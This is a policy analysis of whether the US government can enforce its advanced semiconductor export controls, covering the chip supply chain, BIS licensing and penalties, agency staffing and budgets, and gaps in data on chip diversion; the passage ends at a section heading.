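# Whether the US Government Can Enforce Its Semiconductor Export Controls

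## How chip export controls are enforced

Export controls are legal limits on what firms and individuals may send abroad. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 it extended them to the advanced semiconductors used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and to the machines that make such chips. The main target is China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency within the Department of Commerce, writes the rules, decides who gets an exemption and punishes violations. BIS says it worries that China could use the chips to modernize its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by Congress's audit office.

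Honest sellers comply with a control of this kind as soon as BIS publishes it. To stop other sellers, the government needs staff, money, data, analysis and legal powers, which together make up its enforcement capacity. People disagree about whether that capacity is sufficient, and the answer depends on details of how chips travel and what the law requires of the people who handle them.

### The path of a chip

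Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. Like its rivals, it designs circuits with specialized software and sends the files to a manufacturer. US law applies at this step because the software and technical data are themselves controlled. The controls also affect what companies design. The 2022 rule set performance thresholds, and Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that fell below them. BIS judged that these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and tightened the thresholds a year later, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Enforcement could not have prevented those sales, because they were legal.

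The manufacturer, or foundry, is usually in Taiwan and depends on equipment from elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Because a foundry's customer may be a front for somebody else, a BIS due diligence rule has required foundries since January 2025 to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip. Foundries can overcome this presumption in several ways, such as by showing that the chip's designer is on a BIS list of approved firms. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a survey by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, notes that the same rule introduced new reporting duties and a customer-vetting form.

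The next step is packaging, in which a specialist firm cuts the finished silicon wafer into chips, joins them to memory, seals them and tests them. The presumption about data-center chips also applies to packagers, and a packager can itself be a company that exporters need a license to ship to. *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes an exporter that made 74 shipments to a Chinese packaging and testing company without the required license. One of the exporter's customers had designated the packager, and a data entry error kept the packager's name out of the exporter's screening system.

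A server maker then mounts the chips, often eight at a time, in a machine that also holds processors, memory and networking gear. It sells the machine to a cloud company directly or through distributors, and the chips begin to pass among firms that the designer may never have dealt with. American rules continue to apply as the chips change hands. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports (moves from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (moves to a new holder inside the same country). David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that BIS had fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent in-country transfers to blacklisted companies (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*).

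The last two holders are the data center that runs the servers and the customer who rents time on them. Renting is the awkward case, since the customer gets the use of a chip and nothing crosses a border. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under the export control statute, and the bill went to a Senate committee, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket. BIS has since covered part of this ground by regulation: from November 19, 2026 a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. (The agency's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), speaks of "super intelligence (SI)" chips where earlier documents had "AI".)

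US law applies in some form at every step, but some of the people it binds have much more to lose than others. A designer in California has assets, executives and a reputation within reach of an American court, while a reseller in a third country may have only a rented office and a bank account.

### The legal framework

The governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), gave export controls a permanent legal basis. Before it, BIS had relied on emergency powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress amended ECRA in August 2025 to make BIS report more to lawmakers on its licensing. Jones Day's *New Legislation Expected to Increase Congressional Oversight of U.S. Export Controls* (2025) predicts that this change will draw attention to deals with controversial buyers. BIS sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which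 it can revise quickly. It issued the main chip rules as "interim final" rules, which took effect before the public had finished commenting, partly to keep buyers from stockpiling in the meantime.

The basic tool of export control is the license, which is government permission to send a particular item to a particular destination or buyer, or for a particular use. Most trade does not need a license, but a transaction in or around the chip industry can require one for any of four reasons.

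- The item is on the Commerce Control List, which defines controlled goods by technical parameters, and the destination is one for which that entry requires a license.
- The recipient is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organizations to which controlled goods may not go without a license.
- The use is a restricted one, such as making advanced chips in China, even if the item itself is ordinary.
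- An American citizen or company is helping with a restricted activity, even if no American item is involved.

Exporters now need a license to send the most capable AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, to two further groups of countries that raise security or missile-proliferation concerns, and, since November 2026, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. In those five, qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A license requirement is not always a ban. BIS long reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", but since January 2026 it has reviewed some of them case by case if the exporter meets conditions on security, testing and production.

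Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls can apply to a chip even if a Taiwanese foundry makes it and a Taiwanese firm puts it in a server bound for Malaysia. A foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major components are. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. A December 2024 expansion added foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip. CSIS concludes that the rule defines origin so broadly that this includes "effectively all chips on earth".

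US export controls can apply to goods made abroad. Two German subsidiaries of the engineering group Robert Bosch made sensors and automotive software in Germany, using equipment and microcontrollers that were products of American technology. Because the subsidiaries also knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users, they needed American licenses. Bosch paid about $36 million in June 2026.

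A separate test applies to foreign goods that contain American parts. If the controlled American content falls below a set share of the goods' value, called the de minimis level, the goods are not subject to the EAR, although BIS has removed this exemption for some chip-related items. After a customer was placed on the Entity List, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, moved assembly and testing of partly American-made machines to South Korea and treated the finished machines as foreign-made. Its compliance staff had used a test of origin from customs law that is not in the EAR. The company settled in February 2026 for about $252 million.

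In civil cases, shipping a controlled item without a required license is a violation even if the shipper meant no harm, so a data entry error is no defense. But many of the rules that matter for diversion (delivery to a destination, user or use other than the one declared or permitted) apply only to a person who has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user. The EAR define knowledge broadly, and lawyers speak of "reason to know". It includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials may infer it from a person's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of facts. A criminal conviction also requires prosecutors to show that the defendant acted willfully.

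The standard gives companies a reason to ask questions, because a seller who ignores warning signs is liable for what those signs would have revealed. It also protects a designer who sells in good faith to a plausible distributor whose customer turns out to be a smuggler. Good faith is easier to show the further a chip has traveled. Defenders of the standard think this is fair because nobody can police strangers. Critics say it rewards sellers for learning only enough to show good faith.

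### Who does what

BIS has a licensing side and an enforcement side. Licensing officers write the technical rules and process applications. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications, and disagreements can be escalated through three interagency bodies to the President. An executive order gives BIS 90 days from an application's registration to decide it or escalate it. Commerce (BIS's parent department), Defense, Energy and State also sit on the committee that amends the Entity List, and Treasury takes part without a vote. Defense and Energy contribute technical knowledge, while State contributes knowledge of foreign relations and runs the separate licensing system for weapons. Treasury mainly handles financial sanctions, but BIS says the November 2026 rule was written by, and at the direction of, Treasury and the National Security Council.

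At BIS, special agents in the Office of Export Enforcement investigate suspected violations, while the Office of Enforcement Analysis develops leads and assesses the parties to transactions. Export control officers posted abroad visit foreign buyers and work with local authorities. Homeland Security has its own investigators, and its officers at ports can hold or seize shipments. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, also investigates, often in cases of suspected espionage or foreign state involvement. Since February 2023, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force has brought several of these agencies together on cases involving advanced technology.

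Much of this work overlaps, but in GAO's breakdown three enforcement tasks each belong to a single department. Only Justice can prosecute, and only Commerce carries out end-use checks and audits and can impose administrative penalties under the EAR. Assigning more FBI agents to chip cases would therefore not by itself increase routine inspections of data centers in places like Johor.

### From lead to penalty

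Suppose an American server maker gets a license to sell 100 AI servers to a distributor in Malaysia for use in a named data center there, and the distributor sends them on to Shenzhen.

The case needs a lead, such as a competitor's tip, an intelligence report, an oddity in shipping records or a routine inspection that finds problems. The server maker might also report its own possible violation. BIS gives such voluntary self-disclosures "significant weight" when setting a penalty, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2024). BIS analysts would compare the lead with the license file and any information they hold on the distributor.

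If a lead looks promising, BIS can request an end-use check, in which an officer visits the data center and asks to see the servers, ideally matching their serial numbers against the sales records. BIS completed 1,509 such checks in 62 countries in fiscal year 2023, covering all kinds of goods, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Compliance Common Violations and Potential Penalties*. The officer has no police powers in Malaysia and depends on the cooperation of the host government and the firm. If the servers are missing, that is strong evidence they were diverted, but by then they are in China.

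Investigators can get more evidence within the United States. BIS can subpoena the server maker for contracts, emails and payment records, which the EAR require companies to keep for five years. At this stage, investigators usually try to establish what the seller knew, such as whether the distributor had refused to say who would operate the data center or had ordered more servers than the building could power.

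While the investigation runs, BIS can try to stop further losses with a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from all trade in items under the EAR. The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement can issue one without hearing the other side if it is needed to prevent an imminent or continuing violation. An order lasts up to 180 days at a time, but can be renewed for up to a year where there is a pattern of violations. It also bars anyone else from joining the company in an export transaction under the EAR, so it can hurt a foreign distributor that no American court could fine.

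The case can then proceed as a civil matter, a criminal one, or both. In civil cases, an internal review board advises the Assistant Secretary on the position to take, and most companies settle. For criminal charges, BIS or the FBI brings the evidence to federal prosecutors, who need proof of willfulness and a defendant they can arrest. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, faced both civil and criminal penalties after selling to a Chinese customer that was an alias of a military university on the Entity List. Its lawyers eventually spotted the link and worked to end the relationship, but exports to an associated company continued. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and admitted 61 violations of the EAR. Peters puts the BIS penalty at $95 million; the combined civil and criminal total was $140 million. The Justice Department declined to pursue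 charges against Bosch, citing the company's cooperation and its disclosure of its own violations.

In the hypothetical case, the server maker might well owe no penalty if it asked reasonable questions and got plausible answers. The distributor, which is in Malaysia, is the guilty party.

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*). The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because a government shutdown kept statisticians from producing the price data for the 2026 inflation adjustment (OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). Courts and agencies can also order the forfeiture of goods and proceeds, and the Secretary of Commerce can deny a person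 export privileges for up to ten years after certain convictions.

Peters told Congress that the maximum civil penalty is too low to deter violations, and compared it with the roughly $1.2 million per violation available for illegal arms exports. The comparison matters less for AI chips. A single high-end AI server costs more than about $187,000, and above that price the maximum penalty is twice the transaction value rather than a fixed sum. The $252 million settlement with Applied Materials was the maximum under this rule, which implies sales of about $126 million.

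A bill introduced by Congressman Keith Self would raise both limits on fines, to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 44 votes to 0 in April 2026 (Congress Docket, *H.R. 5853*). On the same day and by the same margin, the committee approved another bill that would give the government ten years to bring a case (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026); the general federal limit is five. The higher fines were still pending legislation in September 2026 (CSIS, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, 2026).

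### What would count as adequate

People who call enforcement adequate or inadequate often have different things in mind. Three tests separate them.

Detection is effective if the government finds a substantial share of diversion. Measuring that share requires an estimate of all diversion, including the part nobody has caught. Twenty prosecutions a year, for example, would be impressive if there were thirty smuggling networks but trivial if there were a thousand.

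Enforcement is timely only if the government acts before the goods are lost, because a fine does not recover them. Buyers get most of the use out of an AI chip within a few years, so a penalty after that punishes the seller without denying the buyer anything. Bosch settled in 2026 over a foreign direct product rule that dates from 2020.

Enforcement deters violations when the prospect of punishment keeps people from attempting them. Suppose a seller makes a profit of 50 cents on each dollar of diverted chips, and the only sanction is a civil fine of twice the sale. The expected fine per dollar of sales is two dollars multiplied by the chance of being caught, so the trade loses money on average only if that chance is above one in four. If the fine were four times the sale, the chance would only have to be above one in eight. The threat of prison or of losing export privileges lowers the required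 chance further. It is higher for a shell company with nothing to seize, because the government can't collect the fine. Enforcement may therefore deter Applied Materials but not the distributor in the example.

Some observers think BIS is too small, and that more agents, analysts and officers abroad would fix most of the problems with enforcement. Others think the government cannot track chips after they are sold, so extra investigators would have little to investigate. Defenders of the current system say large penalties and large companies' compliance departments already keep most of the trade lawful. Still others think political decisions about what to control, whom to list and when to hold back matter more than anything an enforcement agency does afterward.

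## The view that the enforcement agency is too small

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, thinks his enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that enforcement resources are "spread too thin" and that his officials have more cases and leads than they can handle. Axios's *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) noted that Kessler was already asking for more money when agencies across the government faced steep cuts. Agency heads often make such requests, but people outside the administration agree with him. In December 2024, Senate subcommittee investigators who had studied how American chips reach Russian weapons concluded that BIS lacked the resources to enforce its semiconductor controls. Former congressman Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,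 urged Congress in *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) to grant the administration's 2027 request in full. Carson wrote that smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of AI chips into China, often through shell companies, and that countering them takes more officers on the ground and better technical systems.

The argument for this view depends on BIS having more good leads than it can investigate. Fines deter smugglers only if the chance of being caught is high enough, and an unread tip does not raise that chance. If BIS does have such a backlog, hiring more agents would make punishment more likely without a new statute or technology for tracking chips.

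BIS's workload has also grown. The bureau took over licensing certain firearms exports from the State Department in 2020, and in 2022 it became responsible for the chip rules and a large set of controls on Russia. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), the bureau processed 53 percent more license applications in fiscal year 2023 than in 2013 and added 465 parties to the Entity List, up from 185.

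### What Congress has paid for

Congress raised BIS's appropriation from about $94 million in fiscal 2013 to $191 million in 2024, an increase of 52 percent after inflation, and the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But most of the new positions were not for export controls. GAO found that 104 of the 182 went to an office that Congress began funding in 2022 to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of American networks and vehicles. The licensing side had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while enforcement grew from 171 to 247.

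BIS's 2025 appropriation was again $191 million, but that March the White House budget office withheld about a tenth of it, $20 million that Congress had labeled emergency funding. Senators of both parties objected, as the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter reported in *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The withholding affected only 2025 money. Two months later the administration asked Congress for the largest increase in the bureau's history, and in 2026 it asked for a larger one.

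| | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration's request | $303 million | $450 million |
| House committee's bill | $303 million | $450 million |
| Senate committee's bill | $211 million | $414.2 million |
| Enacted | $235 million | Nothing yet (early December 2026) |

House appropriators offered everything the administration wanted for fiscal 2026, Export Compliance Daily reported in *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The Senate committee offered an increase of only a tenth, according to the newsletter's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final sum was much closer to the Senate's. President Trump signed the bill on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

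The two chambers are closer on funding for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in May 2026 by 32 votes to 28. Its summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, lists the full $450 million for BIS. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its text on November 12. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million for the bureau, which would still be an increase of about three quarters.

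Neither bill is law. A stopgap measure keeps agencies running at 2026 levels until December 11, and senators expect another to last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A stopgap normally excludes money for new programs unless Congress writes in an exception. The White House has requested many exceptions. Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*, lists missile defense, submarines, a moon program and wildfire suppression as the notable ones and does not mention BIS. For now, the bureau is spending at a rate of $235 million a year and cannot begin the hiring that Kessler described in July on the scale he wants.

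### Cases per agent

The most specific evidence of a shortage is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. According to its summary, enforcement agents carry an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, though a later page gives the average as 23 cases. FBI and Homeland Security agents who work on similar export cases typically carry 6 to 10. According to the request, the BIS agents' load "prevents them from addressing many potential violations". BIS had about 150 criminal investigators at the time, working from nine field offices, three smaller offices and desks borrowed from other agencies. A former senior BIS agent said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that most field offices have about 10 to 12 agents.

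Coverage was even thinner abroad. In 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers in ten cities, including Singapore, Dubai, Taipei and Hong Kong, but none in Malaysia. The bureau had completed just over 1,440 end-use checks in the previous fiscal year. Agents also fly out from the United States to do some of these checks, but if the 12 officers had done them all, each would have averaged one every other working day, with little time left to build relationships with local customs officials. By July 2026 Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials overseas, and he wants 65.

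The 2027 request would more than double the enforcement unit, from 299 positions to 669, and raise its budget from $122 million to $301 million. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) list 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases, and 38 engineers on the licensing side. The 40 additional officers abroad are probably among the 290 agents, because the unit's total would not add up otherwise. That would leave about 250 new agents to work cases in the United States.

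The new agents' effect on caseloads depends on how fast they arrive. Suppose that BIS starts with 150 agents and 3,900 open cases, or 26 each, and that the full request becomes law in March 2027. Suppose too that the bureau hires 125 domestic agents evenly over the first year and 125 over the second, that nobody leaves, and that the number of open cases stays the same. Finally, suppose that each new agent trains for six months, carries half a load for the next six, and then carries a full one.

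| | Agents, counted by the load they can carry | Cases per full load |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 150 | 26 |
| March 2028 | 181 | 22 |
| March 2029 | 306 | 13 |
| March 2030 | 400 | 10 |

On these assumptions, BIS agents would reach the top of the FBI's range three years after the money arrived. The load would hardly fall in the first year, when the bureau would be paying recruits who could not yet do much. BIS has hired some agents since it published the figure of 150, so the starting point here is slightly too pessimistic. But BIS has been rather optimistic in its own planning. In its 2026 budget request, it counted 226 new enforcement positions as 176 full years of work in the first year, which assumes that the average recruit would start within about three months of the beginning of the fiscal year. Congress did not pass that year's budget until nearly four months into the fiscal year.

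The number of cases will also change. If it grew by 10 percent a year, 400 agents would have 13 cases each in 2030. If a third of the leads now waiting turned into cases, they would have 12 each. The 57 people whom BIS wants for generating leads and supporting prosecutions would also add to the caseload if they do those jobs well. Caseloads can therefore be high because detection is improving, or low because nobody is looking for violations.

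The comparison with the FBI is also uncertain because export cases range from a single late filing to a network of shell companies, and BIS does not publish how many of each it handles. If many are small, 26 cases per agent may be a lighter load than it seems. But BIS is very probably short of investigators, because only a very large share of small cases could explain a gap this wide, and there are also 19 leads waiting per agent.

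### Departures and slower licensing

BIS was losing staff while it asked for hundreds of new positions. Its head count fell by 101 people, or 19 percent, after 2024, according to federal personnel data in a spring 2026 Bloomberg News article, reprinted in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Nearly a fifth of the staff who write rules and process licenses had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Ten of the 12 most senior jobs on the licensing side had changed hands since the start of 2025, and an office that worked with allies on export controls was empty. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they did their jobs.

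The bureau's unfilled positions complicate the case for a larger budget. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of its 585 funded positions were vacant, so it employed about 533 people. Subtracting 101 leaves roughly 430. The 2027 request implies that Congress had by then funded about 630 positions. If so, around 200 of them, almost a third, were vacant in early 2026. BIS hoped to add 100 people by July. Even if it did, it would have to more than double its staff to reach 1,077, and it would compete with chip companies and law firms for many of the recruits.

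Licensing slowed over the same period. The number of licenses BIS processed fell by about 25 percent in 2025. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, waited an average of 76 days in the first half of the year for licenses to ship chips to allies such as Canada and Japan. The average for all licenses was 38 days in fiscal 2023.

Other explanations for the delays fit at least as well as the departures. The person familiar with the bureau pointed to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent drop in applications. Together these could account for the whole fall in volume, since 85 percent of the usual applications, handled in 88 percent of the usual days, comes to 75 percent of the usual output. They do not explain the waits, because the shutdown came in the autumn, after the 76-day average, and fewer applications ought to have shortened the queue. A better explanation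 is that, soon after the administration took office, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted for months. Several people also told Bloomberg that Kessler insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license, which his predecessors rarely did. The person familiar with the bureau denied that closer control by its leaders had caused a backlog. If it did, more licensing officers would not have cleared the backlog, because the files would still have had to go through Kessler.

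The loss of licensing staff still matters to enforcement because agents depend on their work. Before prosecutors can charge someone with exporting an item illegally, an engineer on the licensing side has to determine that the item needed a license, and may have to explain this in court. In 2025 BIS had 33 technical staff doing this work for about 150 investigators. The 38 engineers in the 2027 request are meant to keep it from becoming a bottleneck.

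The request offers much less to companies that are trying to obey the rules. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) notes that it contains nothing about reducing the license backlog or improving guidance, and mentions reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. Sheppard Mullin is a law firm that sells export advice, so it has an interest in making this criticism. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), a CSIS analysis, also finds that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. Enforcement includes getting honest firms to screen their customers properly, and they do that better when BIS staff will answer their questions.

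### Whether agents pay for themselves

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defends the request by arguing that the government collects far more in fines from the companies agents catch than it spends on the agents. He made this argument to House appropriators in April 2026, as Roll Call reported in *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. According to Sheppard Mullin, he has put the return at "between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually".

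Peters told Congress that the enforcement unit had $87 million in funding in fiscal 2025 and brought in $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. The total was 3.2 times its funding, but about half of it probably came from one company, Cadence, whose combined civil and criminal penalties were $140 million. For the previous fiscal year, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported about $11.5 million in civil penalties and criminal fines, and less than $30 million even with forfeitures and restitution added, on an enforcement budget of $86 million.

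The bureau prefers to cite a longer-term average of more than $3.3 million in penalties per agent per year since 2012. Two large cases raise that average substantially. The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE incurred penalties of $1.19 billion in 2017, and Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, incurred $300 million in 2023. One case also made up most of the total in the first six and a half months of fiscal year 2026, when BIS imposed over $258 million in civil penalties, by Sheppard Mullin's count, including $252 million against Applied Materials.

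So the average return per agent is a poor guide to what the next agent would bring in. The 2027 request includes nearly $152 million for the 290 agents and 23 support specialists. To match Lutnick's lowest multiple, they would have to bring in about $456 million a year, well over one and a half times what the entire unit collected in 2025. Yet BIS already pursues the largest corporate cases with the people it has. Peters said that it concentrates on the areas most likely to deter others, and an understaffed agency is unlikely to pass up a possible $250 million settlement. The cases it is not pursuing are more likely to involve resellers and shell companies, which have little money to pay fines.

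Those may be the cases that matter most for keeping chips out of China. An agent who stops a shipment in a Singapore warehouse has done the job, even though it brings the Treasury no money. If BIS had to justify its agents by the fines they bring in, it would have a reason to send them after wealthy American manufacturers. The budget request is easier to defend as a security expense. At $450 million, the whole bureau would cost less than twice the amount of the Applied Materials settlement.

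### How large is large enough

Kessler presumably did not mean "orders of magnitude larger" literally, since that would be at least a hundredfold increase, to some 30,000 enforcement positions. But the request for 669 positions does not come from any published calculation either.

GAO looked for a workforce assessment at BIS. Under federal guidance, agencies should plan their workforce two or three years ahead, based on what the work consists of and how long each task takes. BIS last did this for the whole bureau in 2016. That assessment recommended how the bureau should grow from fiscal 2018 through 2022, but the bureau stopped mentioning it in its budget requests after 2017. Officials could not tell GAO whether anybody had used it after that, because the employees who had worked on it had left. In March 2024 BIS produced another document that it called a workload assessment, and said the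 numbers came from a staffing model. GAO asked for the underlying analysis but did not receive the model.

BIS did give GAO counts of its activities. End-use checks, for example, rose by 46 percent between 2013 and 2023, close to the 44 percent growth in enforcement positions by 2024. This is roughly what one would expect, since officers can only make as many visits as they have time for. These counts measure how much work the staff did, but working out how many staff BIS needs would require estimating how many checks and investigations are worth doing and how many hours each takes.

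BIS's requests suggest that it has raised its staffing target. In 2025 it wrote that 193 more agents would reduce its caseload to between 6 and 10 per agent. Its own figures barely support this. If 150 agents have 23 cases each, the total is 3,450, or about 10 each for 343 agents. With the other published figure of 26 cases per agent, they would have more than 11 each. Congress then funded 52 more enforcement positions than the unit had in 2024. If all of them had gone to agents, BIS would have been 141 short of its target, but it asked for 290. Its caseload may have jumped since then, or it may have decided to do more than match the FBI, as the plan for officers abroad suggests. Kessler did not explain in his testimony how he arrived at the number.

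BIS officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discourages them from forecasting beyond the next budget request. Their concern is reasonable. Within two years the bureau has had a tenth of its budget withheld, received a budget a quarter larger than the previous one, but four months late, and started a new fiscal year on stopgap funding while both chambers of Congress considered nearly doubling its budget. But this uncertainty makes it more useful to have a plan that ranks what the bureau would do with each additional sum. GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan in June 2025, and the Commerce Department agreed.

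The caseloads, the backlog of leads and the handful of officers abroad all suggest that BIS is too small, and the lack of a plan is not evidence otherwise. Hiring a few hundred more investigators seems to carry little risk of waste, but Congress cannot tell how many more would be enough. The House and Senate bills for 2027 differ by about $36 million, which would pay for some 75 agents and support staff at the costs given in the budget request. BIS has published nothing that shows which investigations would go undone without them.

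## The view that the government cannot see where chips go

Matt Borman worked at BIS for more than two decades and left in early 2025 as one of its most senior licensing officials. He thinks the bureau's next big advance would be "to know what's leaving third countries and where is it going", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. He compared this with a change in George W. Bush's second term, when BIS first got good information on what actually left the United States under its licenses. Before that, BIS knew mainly what it had permitted, and companies use only about half of the licenses it approves.

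People who share Borman's concern usually want more staff too, but they think a lack of information limits enforcement more than a lack of agents does. An agent can follow a lead only if some record connects the seller to the place where the chip ended up, and for much of a chip's journey no government holds such a record. If that is right, doubling the number of agents would not supply the missing records.

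The best evidence for this view is how often outsiders have discovered the violations. TSMC, the largest foundry, made millions of chip dies (the pieces cut from a silicon wafer) for the Chinese firm Sophgo, and they went to Huawei, which is on the Entity List. According to Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026), a company that takes chips apart to see who made them found the link and told TSMC, which told BIS. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in 2024 that BIS put the Chinese supercomputer firm Phytium on the Entity List only after the Washington Post had written about it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read 24 contracts for military AI systems in China, which the buyers had posted publicly, and found that American companies had designed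 nearly all the chips they could identify.

These cases probably make BIS seem to know less than it does, because outsiders publicize what they find, while investigators keep quiet until they bring charges. For example, BIS agents helped obtain the indictment of three people over an alleged multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia, a case Kessler cited to Congress in July 2026. But BIS learned only third-hand about the millions of dies for a blacklisted company, which is about as large an apparent violation as it could expect to face.

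### What officials can look up

When goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight agent normally files an electronic declaration in the Automated Export System, which the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection run. The declaration names the exporter, the foreign consignee and any intermediate consignee. It also gives the destination country, a description of the goods, their quantity and value, the export control classification and any license number. The filer must state whether the consignee is a direct consumer, a government body, a reseller or something else. The declaration has no field for computers' serial numbers. If the consignee is a reseller, the declaration may contain nothing about the reseller's customer.

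A larger gap is that the system covers only goods that leave the United States. Taiwanese manufacturers assemble many of the world's AI servers in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere, and no one files an American declaration when a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule still applies to that server, so the controls cover many shipments that the main trade database does not record.

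License applications contain more information. The applicant names the purchaser, the end user and the intended use, and officials can ask questions before they decide. But an application describes a planned sale and does not show that it took place, and exporters file one only where the rules require a license. Until November 2026, an exporter could generally send AI servers to Malaysia without a license if it had no reason to suspect a forbidden user, so BIS had no applications for one of the region's main destinations. The new license requirement will give BIS control as well as information, though it will not provide information about exempt buyers.

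Applicants often attach an end-user statement, in which the buyer promises to use the goods as described and not to pass them on without permission. The statement identifies someone to blame if the promise is false, but it is not evidence of where the goods are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee quotes Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, as saying that export control systems are "based entirely on trust" that recipients will not re-export what they receive.

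Foreign customs services hold the records Borman wants of goods leaving third countries. Some governments publish or sell details of individual shipments, and data companies collect them. Others release only totals, so American officials depend on the host government's willingness to look up a shipment. Even a complete set of foreign customs records would be hard to use, because international tariff codes put AI servers in the same categories as ordinary computers. Customs services also record only goods that cross a border. A sale from one company in Johor to another is an in-country transfer under American rules, but Malaysian customs would have no reason to know about it.

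Companies' own sales records are much more detailed. Manufacturers track serial numbers for warranties and repairs, and their emails may show what a salesperson thought of a buyer. BIS can subpoena all this from a company in the United States, but it has to know whom to ask and roughly what about. Subpoenas therefore help BIS develop existing cases but rarely uncover new ones. They are also hard to enforce against a distributor with no American presence.

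Some companies voluntarily disclose their own violations. These disclosures usually include a documented account of the transactions and can reveal a weakness officials had not thought of. But they cover only what the company noticed and chose to report, and few professional smugglers will submit one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request*, the bureau (BIS) also gives credit to companies that report someone else's violation, which helps it learn about violations by competitors and customers.

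Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn what no company would report, such as a military institute's plan to buy chips through a front company. Their information is incomplete because they have many other targets, and it is often too secret to show to a jury or to an exporter who is about to ship. Banks also provide leads through suspicious activity reports, although payment records show only who paid whom, not where the goods went. Banks filed more than 450 of these reports under a new code for Russia sanctions between the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the end of fiscal 2023.

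Finally, BIS can buy data. Vendors sell company registries, shareholder lists, shipping records, court filings and procurement notices from many countries. These are useful for showing that two apparently unrelated firms share an owner or an address, but less useful for locating a particular machine. Teardown reports of the kind that exposed the Sophgo chips are very strong evidence because an analyst has physically examined the chip, but they come after the restricted buyer has already obtained the chips. Banks wants BIS to contract with teardown firms so that it learns of their findings sooner.

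### One server in Johor

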